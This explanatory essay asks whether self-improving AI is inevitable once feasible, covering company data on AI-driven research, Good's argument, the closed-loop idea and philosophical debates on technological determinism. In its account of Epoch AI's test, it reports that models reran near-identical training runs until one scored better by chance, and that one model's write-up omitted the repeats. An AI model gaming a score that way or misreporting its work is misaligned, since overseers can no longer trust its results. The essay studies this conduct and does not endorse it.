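# Is self-improving AI inevitable once it is feasible?

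## What self-improving AI is and how far it has come

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that builds better AI. If designing a machine takes intelligence, a sufficiently intelligent machine can take over the design work, and each generation may produce the next one sooner. For decades this was a thought experiment. In 2026 the frontier companies, which train the most capable models, began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI performs, and some of their leaders called for a slower pace. People now disagree about whether anyone could decline to build the technology once it is feasible, meaning that an existing actor could afford to build it with known methods. Much of that disagreement depends on what the technology is and which parts of it already exist.

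### How a frontier model is made

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. In a long first training run, computers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. In the shorter runs that follow, together called post-training, the model attempts tasks such as programming, and computers adjust the weights to make the behaviour that led to success more likely.

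Most of the staff's work happens around these runs. Someone has an idea, such as a new rule for learning from failed attempts, and turns it into code or has a colleague do so. The team tries it on a small model first, because a full run ties up thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) for weeks or months. Many ideas fail at this stage, and others work on the small model but fail on a large one. The remaining ideas go into the full run, which engineers watch for crashes and odd behaviour. Testers then measure what the new model can do and whether it is safe to release, and the team uses their results to come up with new ideas.

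Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided this work into six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate) and over sixty tasks. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used these categories to sort what its researchers hand to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and pursue a goal for hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agent use grew in every category between January and August. Agents mostly wrote code in January, and by August they were also giving a good deal of technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their output.

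### Good's argument and three degrees of automation

The classic argument comes from "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

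Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because the fact that each machine designs a better one doesn't determine how quickly the generations follow. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit within 24 months, which is an explosion. Now suppose each generation also includes a three-month training run that cannot be shortened. The pace would then settle at about one generation every three months, which is fast but steady. Good's conclusion requires something like the first case.

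Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Companies disagree on where it starts. Some count any contribution by AI to the next model, while others count only fully autonomous work, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). The looser definition includes using one generation of models to write code for the next, which people have done for years, according to John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who spoke to Fortune.

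Self-improvement in AI can be divided into three degrees, which a hypothetical task illustrates. A company's model programs well in Python but badly in COBOL, an old language that many banks still use.

With AI as an assistant, a researcher notices the weakness and suspects that the training data held too little COBOL. She decides to produce practice exercises, asks the model to write a script that generates them, corrects the script, starts a small training run and reads the results. The AI saves her a few days of coding, but the project stops when she is away.

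When AI does most of the research under human direction, a researcher sets a goal and a budget. For example, she might ask AI agents to raise a model's COBOL score from 40% to 70% without making it worse at anything else, using no more than a set number of GPU-hours. The agents search the literature, propose methods, run two hundred small experiments and give her a report. She still chooses the problem, and she decides whether to trust the report and whether to use the method in the next large training run.

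In the closed loop, the system finds its weakness in COBOL through its own tests, without anyone asking about it. It decides that fixing the weakness is a better use of computing power than other projects, fixes it, trains its successor with the fix, tests that successor and hands over to it. People may watch and may be able to stop the process, but no step requires them to act. The term "automated AI research" covers both the directed kind and the closed loop, but Good's argument is about the closed loop.

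### What the companies report about themselves

*When AI builds itself*, an unusually detailed account published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code entering its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research employees in March, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

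Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it does not carry over to real training runs, but comparing models with each other and with people is fair.

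Research judgement is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% the following April. When Anthropic ran a check on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The models have got better at suggesting a next step where a researcher went wrong, but they still fall short of the choices good researchers make when they are doing well.

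All of this is Anthropic's evidence about its own product. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, pointed out that the company published it days after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing. OpenAI's numbers support the same conclusion, though OpenAI has similar interests. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

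### What agents achieve on their own

Agents do best where a program can score each attempt within the hour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to fix ten known faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score from a separate evaluator and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with AI safety experience also proposed methods and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results.

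The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could easily afford the 150 attempts. A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, and in about 60 hours raised its score on an audit of the ten faults to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full process, scored 72%.

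Agents did much worse on open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and the open web. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

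The agents handled the engineering, debugging their machines and running hundreds of experiments without help on the research, but they lacked a sense of when a result was good enough and when to start again. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often on the same grounds as the human experts later did, the agents added caveats but did not change the design. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work, but a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failings.

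Epoch AI tested something in between, an open search for ideas that ended in a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new post-training technique. The testers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After adjusting for the slower training of Sol's method, they found that it achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Sol's write-up omitted the repeats. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still fell short, which suggests that models have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

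So a score alone does not explain the agents' success with the ten faults, since Epoch AI's test had one too. Chen and colleagues also compared agents with untested human proposals, while Epoch AI compared them with an invention that had already proved its worth. The half-hour trials probably helped as well, because they let an agent with ordinary judgement succeed through repeated attempts.

### What could slow the loop

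Computing power is the most obvious limit. A thousand AI researchers would still share one stock of chips, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other obstacles shrink. Experiments also take time. Chen and colleagues note that some faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, and an agent cannot try hundreds of fixes for a fault that takes days to observe. A third limit is judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

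Any of these can hold back the whole process, an effect computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). Speeding up 90% of the work a hundredfold makes the whole about nine times faster, while doing the same for half the work makes it not quite twice as fast. This has already happened at Anthropic, where the people reviewing code became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it.

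The dispute over speed is largely about how much of AI research will stay slow as AI speeds up the rest, a share no one has measured. Anthropic argues that great ideas arrive years apart and that progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, but no explosion from that alone, and they warn of bottlenecks that nobody notices until the present ones are gone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the acceleration has begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. He sees more than outsiders do, but the public figures mostly measure activity (code, experiments,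 hours of agent time), and OpenAI itself expects research to speed up less than that activity grows.

### What is feasible now

Research by AI under human direction is feasible for well-defined problems, and companies use it daily. In September OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The same month, according to Fortune, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under supervision.

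Nobody has yet shown a closed loop, in which a system chooses its own research programme, carries it through a full-scale training run and produces a successor better at doing the same. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028, but says it does not yet know how to get safely from there to full recursive self-improvement.

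## What it means to call a technology inevitable

Nobody has shown a closed loop, yet many people in the AI industry talk as if one had to come. In September 2026 Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described a "collective fatalism in the industry", a belief that whatever people are able to invent, somebody eventually will. Connor Martin is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Two days later Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes which uses of a technology pay. The fatalists and Karpf could both be right, since people use the word "inevitable" for at least four different claims:

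- Someone will build the technology some day.
- Someone will build it soon after it becomes feasible.
- No single actor can prevent it.
- No group of actors can prevent it, even by acting together.

The claims about "some day" and "soon" are predictions, while the claims about prevention concern what people have the power to do. A predicted event can happen even though people had the power to stop it. For example, a city council with the power to save an old theatre may still let a developer knock it down.

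A group may be able to prevent a technology even if none of its members could do so alone. Amodei writes that not building AI may simply leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. That gives one company or country reason to doubt that its own refusal would achieve much, but it doesn't follow that a joint refusal would fail. If exactly six companies are able to build a technology, any one that refuses leaves five that may go ahead, but if all six refuse, nobody is left to build it. However, if all six together could not prevent the technology, none of them could do so alone.

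Six companies that could stop together may never agree to do so. Martin compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. The most defensible form of the inevitability claim is therefore about what people will realistically decide. Someone who holds it can accept that a joint refusal would work but deny that it will ever happen. They then have to argue for that denial on the basis of incentives and politics.

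Each of the four claims can be made as a certainty or as a probability. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes this distinction among people who expect AI to transform society. "Strong" believers think the transformation is certain, and "weak" believers think it is likely. An early strong believer was Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued in 1983 that one could be surer of the outcome than of the technical process that would lead to it. Strictly speaking, only strong believers can call the transformation inevitable. But a 95% chance would matter to a government almost as much as certainty, so the weak form of a claim is worth taking seriously if it comes with a rough probability and a date.

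### Whether, when, by whom and how

Amodei's usage shows that calling a transition inevitable can leave its outcome open. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, he wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Semafor, the same essay treated disaster as plausible but not inevitable. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of catastrophe, arguing that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

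Someone can consistently believe that self-improving AI will arrive and that its outcome is still undecided. But being sure that a closed loop will exist one day also leaves open when it will arrive, who will build it, and whether they will be able to stop it. A company might complete one in 2029, or a government laboratory might do so in 2050. The operators might be able to halt the process between generations, or they might have given up that ability to save time. The date matters in particular because other work continues in the meantime. Martin describes the hope behind pacing as adding "just enough drag" for people to get the safeguards right first, and that hope makes sense even to someone who thinks permanent prevention is impossible.

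Karpf's remark about regulation applies mostly to the form a technology takes and how people use it. Rules that reward some applications and punish others can change a technology a great deal without preventing it from existing.

With self-improving AI, however, choosing what form the technology takes can also decide whether it exists at all. Suppose every country required a person to approve each new generation of models before training began, and the rule held. AI would still do most of the work of building better AI, but nobody would have a closed loop, because a closed loop has no necessary human step. Anyone who says "it is coming anyway, and we can only choose the safeguards" should therefore specify whether "it" means the closed loop or AI that does most of the work, since some safeguards would prevent the closed loop while permitting nearly everything else.

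### What "once feasible" requires

People who agree that a technology will follow once it is feasible may still disagree about when it becomes feasible. In the weakest sense, "feasible" means technically possible. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if nobody has any idea how to make it. In a second sense, "feasible" means affordable, which depends on the price and on who is there to pay it. Few actors can afford a training run that needs thousands of specialised chips, but more can as chips and methods get cheaper.

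Knowing that a technology is possible is different from having the methods to build it. The first company to announce a working closed loop of AI self-improvement would show every rival that one can exist, even if it didn't explain how to build one. A company might also already have all the methods it needs without realising that they would work in combination.

A technology is feasible, in the sense used so far, if known methods are enough to build it at a price some existing actor could pay. This doesn't require anyone to know that the methods are enough, so a closed loop could be feasible today without anybody having noticed. Its feasibility alone would then give nobody a reason to build one, because companies act on what they believe. The prediction that someone will build a technology *soon* after it becomes feasible therefore needs a further premise, that some capable actor will believe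 it can be done and think the attempt worth the money.

Counting only from the time when people know for certain that the technology works might avoid this difficulty, but it would make the claim of inevitability not very interesting. The usual proof that a technology works is a working example, so "someone will build it once we know it can be built" would be true of almost everything.

Decisions also matter before a technology is feasible, because the methods it requires come from research that somebody chose to fund. If nobody develops those methods, the technology never becomes feasible, and a claim about what happens once it is feasible doesn't apply.

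### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, proposed a general version of the "some day" claim that covers this earlier stage. His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom presents this as a bolder form of the expectation that *most* such capabilities will arrive in the long run.

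He argues that research priorities affect the order in which capabilities arrive but eventually stop mattering. If funders neglect one line of work, general progress will in time either open an indirect route to the same capability or make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Applied to AI, this would suggest that even if every frontier company dropped the closed loop tomorrow, better chips and better programming agents might let a small team build one decades later.

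This is a good explanation of why neglect tends not to last, but a weaker one of why a prohibition would not last, because a tiny effort is enough only if somebody is free to make it. Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false in this way, if an important capability depends on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. It could also be false if some possible technology is so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. And a person might accept the conjecture but expect its condition to fail because scientific and technological work effectively ends before it is complete.

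Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no dates, so a closed loop in 2030 and one in 2300 would both be consistent with it. Bostrom himself says that the results depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, on the choices of individuals and institutions, and on chance. He adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

The conjecture is also about capabilities, and more than one technology may provide the same capability. If the important basic capability is producing much better AI quickly, AI research done by AI under human direction might provide it. The conjecture could then hold even if nobody ever runs a closed loop. It is unclear from Bostrom's wording whether a closed loop is a basic capability in its own right or one way of organising the work.

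### Delay and prevention in a worked example

The invented numbers below illustrate the difference between delaying a technology and preventing it. They are not estimates about AI.

Suppose that six actors could build a technology, and that each independently has a 20% chance of doing so in any given year. The chance that none of them succeeds in the first year is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one does is about 74%. If one actor drops out, the chance that at least one of the other five succeeds is still about 67%. This is roughly what people mean when they say that no single actor can prevent a technology.

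Now suppose all six actors adopt a shared rule that cuts each one's annual chance of success to 2%. If *n* actors each have an annual chance *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). For these six, that is 11% over one year and 70% over ten.

| Illustrative case | Within one year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent actors, 20% each | 74% | over 99.9% |
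| Five independent actors, 20% each | 67% | over 99.9% |
| Six independent actors under a shared rule, 2% each | 11% | 70% |
| The same rule, with each actor's chance halving every year | 11% | 21% |
| The same rule at a steady 2%, with all six succeeding or failing together | 2% | 18% |

Under the rule, the technology arrives after nearly nine years on average instead of within a year and a half, and the extra years could be valuable if people use them well. But the rule delays the technology rather than preventing it, because small annual chances add up over a decade. To keep the chance of it arriving within ten years down to 10%, each actor's annual chance would have to fall below 0.2%.

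If the annual chance that someone builds the technology stays the same forever, the technology will almost certainly be built eventually, however small that chance is. But there is no particular reason to expect the chance to stay the same. If inspectors get better at their work and each actor's chance halves every year, the total never rises above about 21%. If costs fall and new actors enter, the chance rises instead. The claim that the technology will be built "some day" therefore depends on whether the effect of falling costs outweighs that of improving controls, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic alone.

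The other doubtful assumption is that the six companies succeed or fail independently. Real companies read the same papers, buy similar chips and watch each other. Suppose all six are waiting for the same missing idea, or rely on the same supplier, so that in any year they all succeed or all fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is then the same as the chance for each, which is 20% without the rule and 2% with it. The technology is therefore much less certain to arrive if the six share a bottleneck than if they work separately. A single actor who controlled the bottleneck might even be able to prevent it from arriving.

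Actors may also respond to each other. If one abandons the rule and returns to 20% while the other five stay at 2%, the group's annual figure rises from 11% to 28%. If the others follow, it returns to 74%. Restraint can spread in the same way. Starting with no rule, an actor who cuts its own chance to 2% lowers the group's figure only from 74% to 68%, but if the other five follow its example, the figure drops to 11%. So one cannot work out how much a single actor matters by removing it from the calculation and assuming the others behave as before.

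### The idle argument

People often infer that if something is inevitable, there is no point in resisting it. Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument. Cicero sets it out in *On Fate* (available in Latin and English from the Logic Museum), using the example of illness. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would have no reason to do anything.

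The classical reply comes from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC who believed in fate. He distinguished outcomes that occur whatever one does from outcomes that occur *through* what one does. Cicero illustrates the first kind with the day of Socrates' death. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, points out that mortality itself is a better example, since the day Socrates dies depends on how he behaves. Cicero illustrates the second kind with the wrestler Milo, who can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent even if he is fated to wrestle there. Similarly, a patient's visit to the doctor and her recovery may be "co-fated", with the visit causing the recovery.

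The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism calls this reply "exactly right", though it notes that fatalism might pose a problem for deliberation on other grounds. The reply works even if determinism is true. As the encyclopedia's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains, prior causes may determine both that I seek treatment and that I recover, and it can still be true that without treatment I would die.

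A closed loop would be an outcome of the second kind. It would exist because people raised money, bought chips, set agents to work and allowed a training run to start. If nobody builds it, it will not exist, and that remains true however confident one is that somebody will. Chrysippus's reply removes one bad reason for not trying restraint, though it doesn't show that restraint would succeed.

The case of a single company is less clear. The technology may well arrive whether or not that company builds it, much as the idle argument supposes. But that would be because five other actors are likely to go ahead, which is an ordinary belief about competitors. The company can check this belief, and it may be able to change what its competitors do. Even if it is right about them, it may still affect when the technology arrives and with what safeguards.

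The Stoics were also said to compare a person subject to fate to a dog tied to a cart, which can trot along or be dragged but ends up in the same place. Many people seem to picture AI this way, with the outcome fixed and only how we get there left to choose. According to the encyclopedia, Chrysippus probably did not mean the comparison that way, since it would make effort futile again. The comparison also fits AI poorly because some of the people carried along by its development are helping to drive it.

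### Predictions that help bring themselves about

Some predictions affect what they predict. In *Against Celsus*, the early Christian theologian Origen reads the oracle given to Laius, the father of Oedipus, as a conditional warning that if Laius had a son, the son would kill him. Laius was free not to have one. A warning like this succeeds when people heed it and the bad outcome never happens, so it would be a mistake to say afterwards that the oracle had been wrong.

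Predicting that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. Fisher and Severini argue that people feel great pressure to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks) if they believe it is inevitable. They conclude that if it does become inevitable, that will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

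Suppose that each of the six actors in the worked example has a 5% annual chance of success if it thinks the others might hold back, but that believing someone is bound to succeed leads each to invest enough to raise its chance to 20%. The belief then raises the chance that at least one actor succeeds in a given year from 26% to 74%. When one does, the people who called it inevitable will seem to have been right, although without the belief nobody would have succeeded in most years. A correct forecast is therefore poor evidence of inevitability when the forecast helped cause the outcome.

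How much this matters for AI is uncertain. Fisher and Severini argue for the effect but do not measure it. A company might automate its research simply because doing so is profitable, in which case persuading it that automation is not inevitable would change little. The mechanism is most plausible for actors who would prefer to hold back and are going ahead only because they expect others to. Credible evidence that others will stop could change their decision.

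### Evidence against each version

The claim that someone will build self-improving AI some day is the hardest version of inevitability to refute, because it has no deadline. If a century passed without a closed loop, someone could still build one in the next. The best evidence against the claim would be an important technology that had stayed unused for a very long time despite being cheap and well understood, under controls that got stronger as it became easier to build. Such a case would make permanent restraint more believable but wouldn't prove it. Evidence that a closed loop is technically impossible would also count against this claim, but not against a claim about what happens once a closed loop is feasible.

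The claim that building follows soon after feasibility is much easier to test. Testing it means defining "soon", perhaps as five years, and looking for technologies that someone could have built but nobody did within that time. A single clear case disproves the claim that building *always* follows soon. Testing whether it *usually* does requires a fair count, which is difficult to get because abandoned technologies are easier to forget than those that were built. Feasibility must also be judged separately from whether the technology was built. Otherwise, every unbuilt technology could be reclassified as "not really feasible", and there could be no counterexamples.

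Evidence against the claim that no single actor can prevent a technology would be a case where one government, company or supplier refused to take part and everyone else stopped, either because it controlled something they needed or because they followed its lead. If a rival carried on after one company withdrew, that would support the claim in that case, but it would not show that the claim holds for technologies with a narrower supply chain.

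If every capable actor refrained from building a technology, and it stayed unbuilt for as long as they did, that would count strongly against the claim that even joint action is useless. A treaty that collapses because its members cheat supports pessimism about what people will realistically decide, but it doesn't show that joint action would have failed, because the members never acted together. Showing that would require a case in which the members kept their word and somebody outside the group built the technology anyway.

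## The case that technology follows its own course

People who expect every feasible technology to be built often believe in technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Most scholars of technology now prefer accounts in which society does much to shape technology. But Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds determinism nearly everywhere in public talk about AI. Its main example is Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, who assumes that AI will transform the country and argues about who will gain and lose.

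### Two claims under one name

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) separated two claims that people often confuse. He started from Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. One claim is that a society's technology shapes its social order. The other, which Marx assumed, is that technology develops in a fixed sequence, so the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill.

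Only the claim about sequence bears on inevitability. Cars changed where people live and work, and would have done so even if their invention had been a fluke. A technology could also be certain to appear and then change very little.

In 1990 the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three senses of "technological determinism". In the "normative" sense, a society values efficiency so highly that it no longer asks whether a technology is good for it. In the "nomological" sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future course for society. In the "unintended consequences" sense, technologies have effects nobody planned. Bimber thought only the nomological sense counted as determinism. It is also the only one that would make a technology inevitable, since people can change their values, and a company surprised by what its model does could have chosen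 not to train it.

### Heilbroner's sequence

Heilbroner believed that technology follows a sequence, so that no society could reach the age of the steam-mill without passing through that of the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. As evidence, he pointed out that inventors often arrive at the same thing at the same time, that technology seldom leaps ahead, and that scientists can predict its general direction decades in advance.

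He also gave two reasons to expect a sequence. People can apply only the knowledge of their time, and they can build only what their industries can make. Hero of Alexandria made a steam device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton were still struggling to fit piston to cylinder in the eighteenth century. Other industries also have to adapt, which takes specialised firms and a lot of accumulated capital.

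The need for prerequisites is a good explanation of why technologies don't come early, but a much weaker one of why they come at all. Students must take the first year of a degree before the second, but some don't return after the first. Similarly, a society that has everything it needs to build a steam-mill may not build one.

Heilbroner limited the sequence to societies "interested in originating and applying such a technology", and he thought social rewards affected where technology advanced. Manufacture with interchangeable parts, for example, began in France and then independently in England, but it did not become established in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition.

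Heilbroner also thought determinism was a problem of a particular period. Since about 1700, markets and science had pushed technology forward in the West while the means of controlling it remained rudimentary, so technical change felt like an outside force to the people living through it. He expected the problem to last until the public gained far more control over technology than it had in 1967. His sequence therefore depends partly on institutions that can change.

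### Technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul left less room for choice. In *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954, he used "technique" to mean methods of organisation, management and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that technique augments itself according to two laws: within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to grow geometrically because techniques combine with one another. In his view, human intervention is only an "incidental cause", and anyone with up-to-date training can make the next discovery. He also argued that technique creates problems that only more technique can solve. For example, when households began to wash their garbage down the kitchen sink, the rivers became polluted, and somebody had to find a way to purify them.

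Ellul's point about combination helps explain why technology speeds up. Going from ten techniques to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. But most combinations are useless, and a fixed number of engineers can try a smaller share of them as the total grows. Somebody has to decide which ones are worth trying, and Ellul's laws don't explain how.

More importantly for AI, Ellul applied his laws only to technique as a whole. He wrote that a particular technique can run into barriers, and that nobody can know even a short time ahead where the next invention will appear. His account of self-augmentation therefore gives no reason to expect any specific technology, such as a closed loop.

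Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) studies the idea that technology follows its own course. Winner, an American political theorist, noticed that people describe technological change in two incompatible ways, often at once: as a process that moves forward under its own momentum, and as the result of deliberate choices that inventors, companies and governments make at every step. Words such as "industrialisation" favour the first description because they leave out the people making the choices.

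Winner gives the example of the American historian Henry Adams, who observed that the useful power the world got from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Adams inferred a "law of acceleration" that was as definite as any law of mechanics and that no human effort could resist. Winner replied that Adams would have done better to cite America's growing population, its new industrial cities and its shrinking frontier. Smooth curves of AI progress can mislead people in the same way. Benchmark scores may rise steadily for years, but they rise because investors keep paying for chips and researchers, and the curve would bend if they stopped.

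Winner did not think that determinism was refuted just because people make the decisions. Many scholars who insist that modernisation was a choice also describe it as irreversible and all-embracing, and they seem to mean it. Refusing modern technology was possible, since nineteenth-century China actively opposed it, but such opposition tended to last only until a colonial power or an upheaval at home ended it.

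### The argument from simultaneous invention

The best argument for inevitability draws on Heilbroner's sequence and on Ellul's claim that anyone with the right training can take the next step. It goes roughly like this:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and nobody can build it until they exist.
2. Once they exist, many people are in a position to take the next step.
3. Several of those people will try, and at least one will succeed.
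4. So removing any one of them would change the date a little but not the outcome.
5. Therefore the technology will arrive whatever people decide.

The main evidence is how often people have independently invented or discovered the same thing. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Adams and Le Verrier both predicted the position of Neptune. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that once its preconditions are in place, an invention becomes inevitable and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

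Some entries on their list are weak. It counts Mendel's 1865 work on heredity together with its rediscovery in 1900, and it includes inventions with disputed origins, such as the telescope. Most of the entries are also findings in science and mathematics. These differ from machines, which have to be designed and paid for, because something like Neptune exists before anyone looks for it. Still, the list has enough solid cases, including the telephone and photography, to show that inventors are often replaceable.

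Most of the discoverers read the same books and worked on the same problems, so they were not always fully independent. But some cases are hard to explain by a shared background. The Japanese mathematician Seki Takakazu and the Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli both found the sequence now known as the Bernoulli numbers, at a time when Japan had little contact with European mathematics. Both results appeared in print after the men had died, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713.

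The sociologist Robert Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made. On this view, that person got there first and everybody else stopped looking. Merton argued in support that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which suggests they expect someone else to make the discovery if they don't. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments.

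That is reasonable evidence about crowded fields, but Merton's proposal is very hard to test as a claim about all discoveries. It counts a discovery as a multiple if two people make it, but also treats a discovery made by one person as a multiple that never had the chance to happen.

### From replaceable inventors to inevitable inventions

Merton himself (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many competent people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders gave only one grant for each problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at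 least for a while.

A simple model illustrates his point. Suppose that 100 researchers each choose one of 100 solvable problems at random and solve it. On average, 26 problems will have two or more solvers, 37 will have exactly one, and 37 will have none. Simultaneous discovery can therefore be common even when many discoveries are missed. With 300 researchers, about 80 problems will have two or more solvers and only five will have none.

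In a second round, researchers would probably solve many of the problems they had missed, as Bostrom's completion conjecture would suggest. But more rounds won't help if a law, a taboo or a lack of money keeps every researcher away from a problem.

We can't use the historical record of simultaneous inventions to estimate how often people leave feasible technologies unbuilt, because it contains only things that somebody invented. Ogburn and Thomas could have compiled the same list whether people had left five feasible technologies unbuilt or five hundred. People knew about some feasible technologies and refused them, as later sections describe.

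The last step of the argument, from 4 to 5, also fails as it stands. If Alexander Graham Bell had lost interest in the telephone, Elisha Gray would have supplied one, but a law banning work on telephones would have stopped them both. Independent inventors are good substitutes for each other only when one drops out for a personal reason, such as illness or boredom, and not for a reason that applies to all of them.

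To get from replaceable inventors to inevitability, one has to explain why somebody will always be both willing and free to go ahead.

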